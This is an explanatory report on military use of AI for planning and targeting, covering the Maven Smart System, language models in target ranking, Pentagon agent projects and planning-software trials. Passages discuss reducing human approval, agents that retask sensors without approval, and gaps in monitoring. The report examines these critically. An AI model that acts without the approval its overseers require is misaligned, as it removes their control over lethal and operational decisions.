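# AI in the command of large military operations: why armed forces want it and what delegation risks

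## What does commanding a large operation involve, and which parts could a machine take over?

Military command is the authority to decide what a force will do and to order it done, together with responsibility for the result. In a large operation, with tens of thousands of people on land, at sea and in the air, a commander relies on hundreds of officers to collect reports, draft plans, propose targets, write orders and check the results. Armed forces have begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) for parts of this work, including sorting imagery, proposing targets and drafting plans. Supporters want it to do more, mainly because they expect it to help them decide faster than an enemy can. Critics fear that human approval will become a formality, that machines will escalate wars, and that nobody will be held responsible for what the machines order. Much of the disagreement depends on which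 part of a headquarters' work people have in mind.

### Command, control and staff work

The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019), its manual on how officers direct forces, treats command as personal, held by an individual rather than a headquarters. The manual gives command four elements: authority, responsibility, decision making and leadership. A commander may delegate authority to a subordinate but remains responsible to the next commander up for how the subordinate uses it. Under this doctrine, if the Army let software issue orders, it would still hold the commander responsible for them, and the law has a similar rule.

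Control means directing and adjusting forces so that they carry out the commander's decision. The U.S. Army considers it more science than art, since much of it rests on things officers can measure, such as how fast a column moves, how much fuel it burns, and what a shell does on impact. The U.S. Marine Corps' 1996 manual, *MCDP 6 Command and Control*, describes control as feedback. Commanders use incoming reports to compare the situation with the goal, then issue new orders to close the gap.

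The staff are the officers who gather information, prepare plans and write orders for a commander. Their only authority is the commander's, but in practice they decide a good deal, and commanders do not personally weigh every order. The Marine manual opens with a fictional battle in which a general returns to his command post at three in the morning and his chief of staff offers him the new operations order. He declines to read it because he can no longer focus his eyes and she knows his intent, so she initials it and it goes out.

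An invented example helps show what each headquarters decides. An enemy has mined the channel of a port and hidden truck-mounted anti-ship missiles on the headland above it. A government orders its armed forces to reopen the port within ten days and to spare the fishing town beside it.

The joint force commander, who has authority over land, sea and air forces, decides what "reopened" means, what has to happen first, and how much of the air force's effort the port deserves relative to its other tasks. The Lightning Press' *Joint Planning*, a publisher's digest of US doctrine, describes work at this level as turning national guidance into specific military activities. Below the joint commander, the land, sea and air commanders assign brigades, minehunters and squadrons to those activities. A brigade commander on the coast chooses where to attack and which battalion leads. The battalion commander,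 who has several hundred soldiers, decides which company takes which ridge, when, and with whose artillery.

Planning horizons shrink from weeks at the highest headquarters to minutes at the lowest. The higher the headquarters, the more its commander depends on other people's observations, and the U.S. Marine Corps warns that it is harder to sense how reliable second-hand information is, especially when a screen displays it impressively. Software may therefore be easier to introduce in a campaign headquarters than in a battalion's, because most of what reaches the campaign headquarters is already text, numbers and symbols on a map.

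### Planning, step by step

Most armies plan in roughly the same order. The American version has seven steps, which run from analysing a mission to producing an order, according to The Lightning Press' *Military Decision Making Process (MDMP)*. Joint planners follow the same core steps for a long campaign, a contingency plan or a sudden crisis, according to NDU Press (2017), the publishing arm of the US National Defense University.

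A headquarters starts by analysing the mission it has received. In the Army appendix *Decision Making*, a brigade commander studies the mission and intent of headquarters two levels up, separates the tasks that the order specifies from those it only implies, notes the limitations, and restates the mission. At the port, the specified task is to open the channel. The implied tasks are to protect the minehunters from missile fire, because they cannot work under it, and to keep the coast road bridge intact for supplies. The town and the ten days are limitations. Meanwhile, intelligence officers study the ground and forecast what the enemy will do. Park, Shim and Kim (2026), in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, treat this forecast as decisive because the manoeuvre plan rests on it and may fail if it is wrong.

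Next the staff draft courses of action, each a complete option that states who does what, where, when and with which means. Here they might draft three: land troops on the headland from the sea, drive a brigade up the coast road, or pin down the launchers from the air while the minehunters work at night. The Marine Corps Association's *The Marine Corps Planning Process* requires, among other tests, that options cover all the tasks and differ from each other, so three variants of the coast road option would fail.

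Then the staff test each option against an officer who plays the enemy and tries to wreck the plan. In the air option, that officer keeps the launchers in their sheds and holds fire until the first minehunter enters the channel. The planners respond by writing a "branch", a prepared change of plan for an event they can foresee. In this branch, a company waits by its helicopters, ready to seize the headland. The usefulness of the test is limited by the skill of the person or program playing the enemy.

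The staff then compare the surviving options on days needed, expected losses, danger to the town and demand for fuel. A spreadsheet can add up the scores, but whoever sets its weights has to judge how many sailors' lives it is acceptable to lose to save two days. The commander picks an option, changes it or sends everyone back to work, and the staff turn the decision into orders for each unit.

All this takes time and skill, and staffs do not always do it well. The stated purpose of the U.S. Army's *Military Decision-Making Process*, a handbook for commanders and staffs, is to reverse negative trends in how units planned during exercises. Park and colleagues, who work at South Korean defence bodies and a university, add that wider battlefields and smaller armies strain the process further, and they propose an "AI staff officer" in software. They want to automate planning from mission analysis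 through to the choice of an option, though they describe the product as decision support. They offer only an architecture, and they concede that secrecy makes it hard to judge how mature existing systems are.

### The targeting cycle

Planning settles what the force will do. Targeting settles what it will strike, or affect in some other way, in order to do it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) divides the work into six phases, and at the port they would run like this:

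1. The joint commander sets objectives and guidance: missiles first, and no damage to the town.
2. Intelligence officers develop targets. They build files on a radar, an ammunition store and a command post, and rank them.
3. Specialists called weaponeers work out which munitions would have the wanted effect on each target and estimate the harm to civilians nearby.
4. The commander approves, rejects or amends the list, and the component commanders assign forces.
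5. Units plan their missions in detail and carry them out.
6. Analysts assess the result. If the radar still transmits, it goes back on the list.

Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes the staff involved: an intelligence directorate that also keeps a "no-strike" list of places such as schools, a lawyer who tells the commander the consequences of various strikes, a plans directorate, and an operations staff that issues daily orders to aircraft.

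Soldiers call this deliberate targeting, and it assumes that the target will still be there tomorrow. On the fourth day a drone sees a truck leave a shed on the headland. This starts a faster sequence, which US doctrine calls dynamic targeting and divides into six steps. Operators *find* something that may be a launcher. They *fix* it by establishing where it is and positively identifying it. They *track* it so they don't lose it among the fishing lorries. In the *target* step they check the rules of engagement, the law, the no-strike list and the likely civilian harm, choose a weapon, and someone decides whether to strike. Then they *engage* the target and *assess* the result. NATO (2016) adds a step, *exploit*, before the assessment. People often call the whole sequence the kill chain.

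The Joint Chiefs of Staff observe that finding, fixing, tracking and assessing rely heavily on surveillance, whereas targeting and engaging rely heavily on forces and decisions. That is one reason software enters the process through surveillance tasks. The Joint Chiefs also want the joint commander to specify in advance how much risk is acceptable, so that officers on the scene can act when there is no time to ask. Even without AI, then, time pressure had led commanders to make part of their decision in advance, for classes of cases rather than single ones. Software that acts on a commander's standing guidance would extend this practice.

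### The decision loop

Both processes fit inside a simpler model, the OODA loop, which John Boyd developed to explain air combat in the Korean War. A fighter observes the situation, orients (works out what it means), decides and acts, then observes the changed situation and begins again. The U.S. Marine Corps describes any large force as running many such loops at once, at different speeds. The joint commander at the port may complete one a day, and the battalion commander one every few minutes. The enemy runs loops too, and a side that is consistently faster gains a little with each loop, until the slower side's orders are based on a situation that no longer exists.

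Much of the enthusiasm for AI in headquarters comes from that last claim, but the manual qualifies it. Speed matters relative to the enemy, patience is sometimes right, and rapid action must also be meaningful. Gathering information takes time, and what a commander already has goes out of date while he waits for more. The manual treats this tension as the most important point in its chapter on the nature of command and control.

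Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, uses the observe, orient, decide, act (OODA) loop to separate two kinds of military software. Some products gather and display data, which helps people observe and orient but leaves them to think of the options. Others propose courses of action and so influence the decision. A commander choosing from these proposals may never learn of an option the software left out.

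### What the machine would be

Armed forces are buying software to help with planning, which doesn't require a humanlike body. A body matters at most for leadership. The U.S. Army manual quotes General George Patton, who wanted a commander to be present among his men, "not as a disembodied brain". He may well have been right about morale, but that doesn't settle whether a person or a machine should calculate how much fuel an operation needs.

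Most of the software at issue is either a large language model or an AI agent. A large language model is an AI model trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to follow instructions. It can answer questions, summarise reports and draft a plan, but by itself it only produces text. An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks with many steps, usually with a large language model at its centre. The model writes a request to use a tool, such as a database, a simulation or a messaging system. The surrounding program runs the tool and returns the result, and the model chooses the next step. An agent's abilities therefore depend heavily on the tools and permissions people give it. Depending on these, the same model could read the port commander's map or send orders to the minehunters.

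In 1996 the U.S. Marine Corps held that no artificial intelligence of the day could exercise judgement, because nobody can reduce judgement to rules. Language models weaken that argument because they learn patterns from examples instead of following rules that someone wrote out. They may still lack judgement, and finding out now requires testing them.

Of the qualities that fiction gives the android, tirelessness is the most plausible. Under US doctrine, commanders plan their sleep and hand authority to a deputy while they rest. Software doesn't need to sleep, but its work may not stay sound over a task lasting several days. Fearlessness tells us little about how well a machine would handle risk. The US Army wants officers to accept risk but avoid gambles, and a program with no fear of death could still be too timid or too reckless with other people's lives.

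*Obedient* is the hardest of these terms to define. In the Marine manual's story, a lieutenant reports that the hill she must attack is empty. Her company tells her to wait for the scheduled bombardment anyway, because the battalion wants its timetable kept, and the guns shell the empty hill. American doctrine descends from a German tradition that asked officers to depart from an order when events had made it obsolete, provided they served the commander's intent. An army that wants obedient software has to say whether the software should follow the order or the intent, and then find out which one it does follow.

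### A ladder of delegation

Arguments about "AI in command" often conflate very different arrangements. It helps to rank them by how much the machine is allowed to do.

| The machine | At the port | The person is |
|---|---|---|
| informs | plots ships, mines and suspected launchers on one map | in the loop |
| recommends | ranks the three options and proposes the coast road | in the loop |
| acts after approval | sends the minehunters their routes once an officer agrees | in the loop |
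| acts unless stopped | announces that it will reroute a fuel convoy in ten minutes, then does so | on the loop |
| acts alone | reroutes convoys and reports afterwards | out of the loop |

A human "in the loop" must act before the system can proceed. A human "on the loop" watches and can intervene. With the human "out of the loop", the system proceeds without human input. Software that informs or recommends is a decision-support system. Command becomes automated when software may issue or change orders without a person's prior approval, even if someone can still stop it.

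Drinkall sorts language models in command into three broader categories: chatbots that advise, systems that suggest courses of action but cannot execute them, and agents with authority to act on their own. This leaves out the intermediate levels, where many of the practical choices lie. One of these, "acts unless stopped", has a human precedent. The U.S. Army wants subordinates, as far as possible, to report what they intend and then do it unless the commander refuses. But the commander has trained those people, has seen how they cope with uncertainty, and can hold them accountable afterwards. The arrangement also depends on someone having time to object. Whatever the manual calls it, the machine acts alone if the duty officer has thirty seconds to object and is on the telephone.

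A headquarters can automate some tasks more than others, so saying that it keeps "a human in the loop" means little unless the task is specified. The US Marine Corps noted in 1996 that some control, such as guiding a missile in flight, has to be so quick and precise that only computers can do it. At the port, a ship's defences might fire on an incoming missile without human approval, while software might change fuel deliveries unless someone objects and propose minehunter routes for approval. For strikes near the town, the software might only make recommendations. Defense One reported in March 2026 that Pentagon policy still required humans to select all targets, including those that the Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI-enabled command-and-control software, helps to generate.

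The tasks also depend on each other. An officer who approves a strike on the headland relies on a map. If software sorted the drone footage used to make that map and nobody checked the results, a fishing lorry that the software mislabelled as a launcher would appear on the officer's map as a launcher.

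## What do armed forces use today, and who still decides?

For American officers, the software behind that map is increasingly the Maven Smart System. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in April 2017 to find objects of interest in drone video. Google was the first technology partner and left in 2018 after its employees protested, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. Palantir, a US data-analysis company, took over and added other kinds of data, then tools for choosing weapons, and in late 2024 a large language model. The system now supports nearly every step of the targeting cycle.

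### One truck, followed through Maven

The example of the truck that left its shed on the headland shows how the parts work together. The port is invented, but US officials, Palantir and reporters have described each function.

Maven shows information from many sources on one map, such as drone video of a truck, a satellite photograph of a shed taken that morning, and radio traffic that an aircraft has picked up nearby. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a Palantir conference in March 2026 that officers used to consult eight or nine systems to put such information together, Klare (2026) reported in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. In its demonstrations, Palantir has claimed more than 150 sources of data, including satellites, drones, radar, infrared sensors and intercepted signals.

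The map sits on top of what Palantir calls an ontology, a layer of data that links each digital record to the physical thing it describes. Vincent (2026), in *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*, says these things can be facilities or pieces of equipment. At the port, the drone frame, the radio intercept and the photograph of the shed could all attach to a single object, the truck, so that an officer who clicks on it sees everything on file. But if the intercept came from a different vehicle, the mistaken link makes it look like further evidence against this one.

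In the next step, detection, Palantir's computer vision models, trained on millions of labelled images, draw a yellow box around anything they classify as a potential target. Blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones. A yellow box means only that the pixels resemble earlier pictures of launchers, so the models could mark a fishing lorry as a launcher.

An officer can then ask the software to list targets of one type, such as missile batteries, radar stations, communications nodes or senior commanders, and rank them by strategic importance. The truck would probably rank high on a list of missile launchers. But the joint commander also wants the town spared, and someone has to make the ranking account for that. Otherwise, a launcher parked beside the fish market might be at the top of the list.

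For each target, the software's AI Asset Tasking Recommender suggests aircraft or other weapons platforms and the munitions they should use. According to Klare's account of Stanley's talk, Maven also identifies the friendly unit in the best position to attack and generates a course of action for it, including the direction of attack. Weaponeers and operations officers used to do this work by hand.

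Then a person has to approve. Stanley described commanders choosing a target and a strike package by clicking on a screen. Palantir says its software makes no lethal decisions and that people remain responsible for choosing and approving targets, according to a Reuters report relayed by the Croatian news site tportal in *Pentagon prelomio*. That is consistent with the Pentagon policy Defense One described in March. The officer at the port can still refuse. He may notice that the truck stopped at the ice plant and ask for another drone pass.

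If he agrees, the strike goes ahead from the same screen. Stanley said the military had gone from identifying a target to a course of action to "actioning that target, all from one system". After the strike, the software can process the damage reports and produce a new list of targets within minutes. If a report wrongly records the launcher as destroyed, it drops off the list, and the minehunters sail into its range.

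People still make the decision to strike, but software now does much of the staff work that leads up to it, such as putting objects on the map, labelling them, ranking them and matching them to weapons. This may replace many people. Tom's Hardware reports that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, with about 20 people, matched the targeting output of a 2,000-person cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The comparison is loose, since the two staffs worked in different wars with different sensors and an exercise is easier than an invasion. If it is even roughly right, far fewer officers now look at each target before it reaches the person who approves it.

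### What the language model adds

Armed forces also use AI to process text, which a headquarters works with largely in place of pictures. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) cites US officials as saying that Maven processes about 6 million pages a day for intelligence and operations. At two minutes a page, 25,000 people would each need an eight-hour shift to read that much. No staff could do that, or check that the software had done it well.

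The first language model in Maven was Claude, made by the US company Anthropic. According to Klare, Maven and Claude together produced the target lists by category, ranked the targets and rapidly reviewed damage reports. The Pentagon has since barred Anthropic in a dispute over what the military may use Anthropic's models for, and has recruited OpenAI and other companies to replace it. The function remains, but a new model may rank the same targets differently.

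The clearest description of how such a model is used day to day comes from logistics. U.S. Transportation Command moves troops and cargo for the whole US military. When the war with Iran began in February 2026, the command put data specialists on the floor of its operations centre, beside the officers whose problems they were there to solve. They built about 33 small applications in two weeks, all inside Maven. One scanned incoming State Department cables for any that might affect access to bases or permission to fly over a country. Another let the commander ask each morning what had happened and get a summary of a day's aircraft and cargo movements in about 15 seconds. Ryan Samuelson, the command's chief data and AI officer, told Vincent that the same summary used to take four or five people several hours.

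These are good tasks for a language model. An officer can check a count of late aircraft against the flight records, and a mistake causes only some embarrassment. The cables are harder to check, because if the software leaves out the one in which a government withdraws permission to use its airspace, nobody in the operations centre knows to look for it.

### From a project to the standard system

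In a memo signed on 9 March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a "program of record" by the end of September. Programmes with that status get their own line in the Pentagon's multi-year budget plan, which makes them much harder to drop than experiments. Feinberg also moved oversight from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery, to Stanley's office, and gave the Army charge of future contracts. By then every US combatant command had the system. The Pentagon had raised the ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract from $480 million in May 2024 to $1.3 billion a year later.

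The number of Maven users has grown quickly, though counts differ. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said in September that Maven had more than 100,000 users, up from about 50,000 in January (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Tom's Hardware had reported just over 20,000 *active* users in the spring. The figures may differ because one source counted accounts and the other counted regular users.

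The Marine Corps has published both who may use Maven and how many Marines do. Its first licence, in August 2025, covered selected units on a single secret network. An agreement that took effect on 1 October 2026 lets every command, including the reserves, use Maven on any network its people have clearance for. Yet only about 5,500 Marines used the system in the month before a training summit in August. The Corps has also replaced its manual procedure for filing situation reports with a Maven application. This may matter more than the licence, because units must use the application to file their reports, whether or not their commanders like AI.

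The system could propose targets faster than anyone could strike them, and Stanley now wants it to do more than targeting. He told Harper's conference audience that the military was "really good" at tactical uses but much less good at connecting its supply chains, all the way back to the factories, for a war lasting three or six months. ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* lists logistics, force readiness and budget data among Maven's new uses, and reports his view that the Iran war had shown a need for a clearer picture of the munitions in stock.

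Other command software is on order besides Maven. The U.S. Army is building Next Generation Command and Control, a battlefield network with its own applications and data. It plans to give the full version first to the 4th Infantry Division, at a cost of more than $1 billion for that division alone. The Army hopes to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal year 2032. However, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, found that the Army had neither a unit-by-unit schedule nor an estimate of the lifetime cost, MeriTalk reported. Many Army brigades will therefore keep planning much as they do today for years to come.

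### How fast was the Iran campaign, and how much of that was AI?

Operation Epic Fury, the US air and missile campaign against Iran, began on 28 February 2026. It is the largest operation in which US officials have publicly credited Maven with a central role, and supporters of AI in headquarters often cite its pace. Three figures are in circulation, and their sources differ in authority.

| Period | Targets | Who gave the figure | Average per day |
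|---|---|---|---|
| first 24 hours | 1,000 "processed" | press reports, relayed by Tom's Hardware | 1,000 |
| first 96 hours | over 2,000 struck | Defense Department officials, cited by Terrill | 500 |
| first 38 days | over 13,000 struck | the White House, on 8 April | about 340 |

The last figure is the most reliable, because the White House published it with a partial breakdown: more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air defence targets and 1,450 industrial targets. The first is the least reliable, because "processing" a target might mean striking it or only moving it through the software.

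Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign as head of U.S. Central Command, confirmed less about AI's role than people often attribute to him. In a video briefing on 11 March, he said that his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift data in seconds, so that leaders could decide faster than the enemy could react. He was describing how quickly his staff could sort information. Stanley, who runs the office in charge of Maven, went further in September and said that Maven had helped the military strike the 13,000 targets, though "helped" does not specify how much Maven contributed.

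Much of the pace probably came from elsewhere. The daily average was highest at the start and then fell, to about 320 a day after the first four days, by subtraction. One would expect such a fall if the staff had prepared a long list before the war, through ordinary deliberate targeting, and struck the most valuable and best-documented sites first. If software had been finding targets ever faster, one would expect the average to have risen.

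The supply of targets doesn't seem to have been the limit either. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said in March that Maven could generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. At that rate it would produce the campaign's total in 13 hours. The US military took 38 days, presumably because it had limited numbers of aircraft, missiles, tanker sorties and people to review strikes. Once any of these runs short, extra recommendations wait in a queue, and somebody has to decide which ones to leave out.

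AI probably sped up the steps between sighting something and assigning a weapon to it. Stanley has said that work which used to take hours now takes moments on the screen, and this would matter most for moving targets. Nobody has published a comparison that would settle the question, such as the time from detection to strike with and without Maven for similar targets. The number of targets struck is a poor measure of a campaign because it includes the planners' mistakes, such as the school in Minab that a US missile hit on the first day. Officials blamed that strike on old maps rather than new technology.

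### Towards agents

All of these systems respond to a person's requests, whereas agents would keep working between human instructions. The Pentagon has begun three efforts involving agents that are public enough to describe.

Thunderforge is a planning programme that the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, runs with the company Scale AI. *Securing America's Decision Advantage* (Tadross and Jonker, 2026), written by two Scale AI staff, describes how agents would run thousands of simulations overnight to test a plan's assumptions and compare courses of action. The plan would change as the situation did, whereas written plans take two years and are often out of date by the time they are printed. Most of the paper's account is in the future tense. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that by October the US commands for the Pacific and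 Europe were using the software, and that agents there built simulation scenarios in hours instead of weeks. That report passes on an article promoting a Scale AI publication, so it is fair evidence that the programme exists at both commands but weak evidence of how well it works there. The evidence from separate planning trials is better.

In any case Thunderforge belongs to the slow side of a headquarters. A planner who dislikes a simulated option has days to say so.

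The Pentagon announced the Agent Network on 25 June 2026 as one of seven priority AI projects, with its commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America as partners. AI agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds", as Edwards (2026) reported in *Pentagon Launches 'Agent Network' to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management*. The first uses are military decision-making and "predictive targeting", according to MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management*. Three days later, Defense One published Tucker (2026), *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*. The wording and timing match so closely that this is almost certainly the same project.

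Stanley promised that the network would keep "human judgment at the center of every targeting decision". That promise doesn't obviously cover the other things a headquarters orders, such as moving a fuel convoy, sending a drone to look at a valley or changing which unit has priority for artillery. Pentagon officials also spoke of keeping people in "supervisory roles", which could mean in the loop or on it. At launch the network still had to go through testing and operational evaluation, so its designers may not have answered these questions yet. In November the Pentagon renamed Stanley's office the Super Intelligence Office, as Newsroom America reported, which gives some idea of its ambitions.

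The third, smaller effort is a network of agents that the Marine Corps is testing to help battalions and smaller units make decisions in heavy fighting, when supplies are short and they have lost contact with higher command. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, examined this project and nine others out of the 378 military AI projects that the Pentagon had counted by February. The others include agents that gather data for U.S. Cyber Command behind a single chat-style interface, and software that lets air and sea drones from different manufacturers work together. The Russian newspaper Argumenty i Fakty summarised all ten in *Пентагон намерен внедрить ИИ в бронетехнику и морские беспилотники*.

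The Marine project shows that pressure to delegate is likely to come from units that lose contact with headquarters. A battalion commander without radio contact can't ask the brigade staff for intelligence, fires or a second opinion, and an agent on a ruggedised computer might stand in for part of that staff. The battalion commander would still decide. But the brigade, which would normally notice a foolish plan, couldn't check it, and the agent would have only the data it held when the link went down.

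GAO also surveyed an official from each of the ten projects. Six had identified risks in using their system in operations, which may only mean that they had checked for them. More worryingly, three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system in service, as KJZZ reported in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Ten officials are a small sample, and some of the projects were at an early stage. Still, the Pentagon division meant to help such teams had filled only three of its ten posts.

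Computing power is another obstacle. Agents that run all day use a lot of it, and the Pentagon can't train models on classified data in ordinary commercial data centres. Mazol called computing one of the department's biggest challenges and said the department was asking Congress to fund government-owned centres, along with portable ones for units in the field.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

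People would run the proposed US Autonomous Warfare Command; "autonomous" refers to its weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed the command on 30 September 2026 to bring the US military's scattered drone programmes under a single four-star headquarters. The Pentagon plans to send the president its choice for the first permanent commander by 7 January 2027 and wants the headquarters to begin operating by 1 October, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. Congress must also authorise a new unified command.

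The new headquarters' approved mission is mostly to build, buy and sustain large numbers of cheap unmanned systems, but it could later increase the demand for automated command. One officer can direct a handful of drones by hand. If the headquarters manages to put thousands of them into a single operation, people will be able to assign tasks only to groups of drones, and software will have to divide up the work.

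### Other armed forces

The detailed evidence is mostly American, partly because US officials talk about Maven at conferences and Congress funds audits of it. NATO acquired a version of Maven in March 2025, which suggests that allied headquarters will come to share the software's tendencies as well as its map. In 2022 the United States used the platform to supply target coordinates to Ukrainian forces, so its output was informing commanders in another country's army well before the war with Iran.

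Ukraine also has its own system, Delta, which shows friendly and enemy positions on a shared map. Israel used software in Gaza to propose targets for officers to approve. Both uses involve little delegation, although how quickly officers approved targets in Gaza became controversial.

Russia and China are much harder to judge. Outsiders rely on research papers, procurement notices and official statements, which are better evidence of what an armed force wants than of what its officers use day to day. Park and colleagues' caution about secrecy applies most strongly here. Chinese military theorists write about automating headquarters, but neither their writing nor the absence of photographs shows whether China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), have automated one.

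### Where these systems stand on the ladder

| System | What it does | Rung | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven: detection | marks possible targets on a map | informs | in wide use |
| Maven: lists and weapon matching | ranks targets, proposes a unit and a munition | recommends | in use |
| Maven: tasking | takes forward the strike an officer selects | acts after approval | in use |
| Transportation Command's summaries | report the day's movements | informs | built during the Iran war |
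| Thunderforge | simulates and compares plans | recommends | at two commands, according to its promoters |
| Agent Network | turns intelligence into options | recommends | announced June 2026 |
| Marine Corps agents | help isolated units decide | recommends | in testing |
| Scale AI's alerting agents | redirect sensors to check an alarm | acts alone | a supplier's design |

No system in the table has documented authority to send forces into action without a person's prior approval. On the public evidence, automated command of a large operation does not exist anywhere. Classified systems could be an exception, and so could local practice. For example, a commander might let a staff officer approve software-written orders in batches without anyone outside the headquarters knowing.

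The bottom row deserves more attention than its status suggests. Tadross and Jonker describe agents that detect something odd on a crude sensor and immediately send a better one to investigate, without anyone's approval. This is harmless for a camera on a mast. But if the better sensor is on a drone that was watching over a patrol, the software has taken a resource from one unit and given it to another, a small order of the kind operations officers give all day. Automated command could arrive through many minor permissions to reroute, retask and reschedule, long before any government agreed to let a machine approve a strike.

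Maven is already closer to the upper rungs than its place in the table implies. It covers the path from sensor to strike in one system, and a person has to click partway through. Removing that click, or replacing it with a countdown that an officer can stop, would probably take little new engineering. The main obstacle at present is policy, and at least one supplier is openly arguing to change it, with Tadross and Jonker making the commander's move from "in the loop" to "on the loop" a main theme of their plan.

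## How well do machines plan, and what have the tests left out?

Whether to remove that click depends partly on how good the software's plans are. The US military has paid for planning software since the 1990s, and in several tests it has planned as well as staff officers in a fraction of the time. But most of the measured results come from short tactical problems with reliable information and no live opponent.

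### CADET

In 1996 a company in Pittsburgh began building the Course of Action Development and Evaluation Tool (CADET) for the US Army. A planner gave it a basic plan of 2 to 20 main tasks, in the form of a map sketch and a short statement. CADET expanded the tasks into a detailed schedule for every unit, a job that takes a staff several hours by hand.

At the port, a planner might enter the coast road option as three tasks: advance up the road, seize the headland and protect the minehunters. CADET had a prewritten procedure for each type of task, which worked out the smaller tasks needed in the circumstances. An advance might need engineers if there was an obstacle on the route, or fuel trucks if the vehicles would run low. CADET expanded a task, assigned units to it, chose a route and estimated the time, losses and fuel. It also added the enemy's probable reaction and a friendly response.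 An ordinary laptop could produce a plan of 500 actions in about 20 seconds.

Kott, Budd and colleagues (2016) explain in *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* that they put speed ahead of finding the best possible plan. They considered game theory methods, which look for the best strategy against an opponent who is also choosing well, but rejected them because the software, CADET, had to follow the strategy its user had already chosen. CADET could therefore work out how to carry out the coast road option, but it could not have suggested a landing from the sea.

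To test CADET, the team took five brigade attacks from past Army exercises, along with the original staffs' handwritten schedules, and ran the same sketches through CADET. A retired officer then edited the results, changing no more than 2–3% of the entries. To hide which plans came from a computer, the team prepared every plan in two styles and added spelling mistakes to some of CADET's. Nine officers, mostly colonels and lieutenant colonels, graded the plans without knowing how they were made. On a scale of 1 to 10, where 5 meant typical Army quality, CADET averaged 4.2 and the human staffs 4.4. Each CADET plan took about 0.4 person-hours, compared with roughly 16 for a human one.

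The time saving is probably real, though the 16-hour figure is an estimate from similar exercises and the 0.4-hour figure leaves out the time needed to enter the sketch. The grades are weaker evidence. Nine judges graded four plans each, giving only 36 grades, which varied by about two points either side of the average. A true difference of a whole point could easily have gone unnoticed. The judges also only read the plans, and nobody played them out against an opponent.

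A second trial tested CADET with working planners, as part of a larger set of tools. *AI on the Battlefield* (Rasch, Kott and Forbus, 2002) describes how eight officers at Fort Leavenworth split into two groups of four, one planning by hand and the other with the software, and swapped methods the next day. The officers using the software edited 10–15% of its entries and kept the rest. Plans made with the software led to about the same estimates of losses and time as the manual ones. Rasch and colleagues claim no statistical validity for a trial this small.

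Rasch and colleagues observed that the officers had trouble understanding the computer's schedule, although it used the Army's own layout. They suspect that such a schedule works mainly as shorthand for the people who worked out the plan. If so, software that plans for a staff may leave it with a poorer grasp of the plan, which would matter most when something goes wrong and the staff have to change it.

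CADET remained a prototype, but it influenced a later programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. That programme produced software that the US Army and Marine Corps adopted.

### Deep Green

DARPA's next attempt, Deep Green, was more ambitious because it would keep planning during the battle, whereas CADET produced a plan beforehand. Defense Industry Daily's *DARPA’s Commander’s Aid* describes its main parts. Commander's Associate would turn a commander's drawing and spoken words into a full course of action. Blitzkrieg, a fast simulator, would generate many possible futures from that course of action. Crystal Ball would compare those futures with incoming reports, discard the ones that had become improbable and prompt the commander for new options where a likely future had none.

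Suppose drones at the port saw launchers driving north. The enemy would then seem less likely to defend the headland, and Crystal Ball would prompt the joint commander to decide what to do if the missiles reappeared further up the coast. The USC Information Sciences Institute, which had a $5.9 million share of the work, described the aim as preparing options before they were needed.

Deep Green was also supposed to show commanders the indirect results of their choices. According to AFCEA, a military electronics association, if a commander chose to blow up a bridge, the program would show that his own supplies could no longer cross it and that local people could not get to work.

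DARPA acknowledged in its plans that leaders in the field "generally do not want machine-generated courses of action". It therefore began with software that varied the options people had thought of, and left more independent invention for later.

The drawing tool clearly survived. Adapx received a contract in the programme's third phase for speech and sketch interfaces, Army Technology reported. The result, Sketch-Thru-Plan, lets an officer draw a line on a map while saying what it stands for. In an outside evaluation in 2008, Adapx's recognition software identified 96% of symbols correctly when people spoke and drew at the same time. The tool saves a good deal of clicking, but it doesn't forecast anything. Blitzkrieg and Crystal Ball, which were meant to do the forecasting, have no comparable public record of success.

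### The Air Force's timed trials

The best-known recent figures come from the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), a series of three trials that the US Air Force ran in 2025 at an experimental command centre in Las Vegas.

In the second round, DASH-2, seven teams had two weeks to build software that matched weapons to targets. Six teams came from companies and one from the command centre, according to Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, the Air Force's official account. Human staff produced 3 courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the software produced 10 in about 8 seconds, making it about 400 times faster per option.

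But some of the software's options would not have worked. Major General Robert Claude, who gave reporters these figures, said the errors were subtle, such as failing to allow for the right kind of sensor in particular weather. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) points out that subtle errors are harder for people to catch. Henley reports that the software's accuracy was "on par" with that of people. Both accounts could be true, since people make mistakes too, but neither gives the human error rate for that round.

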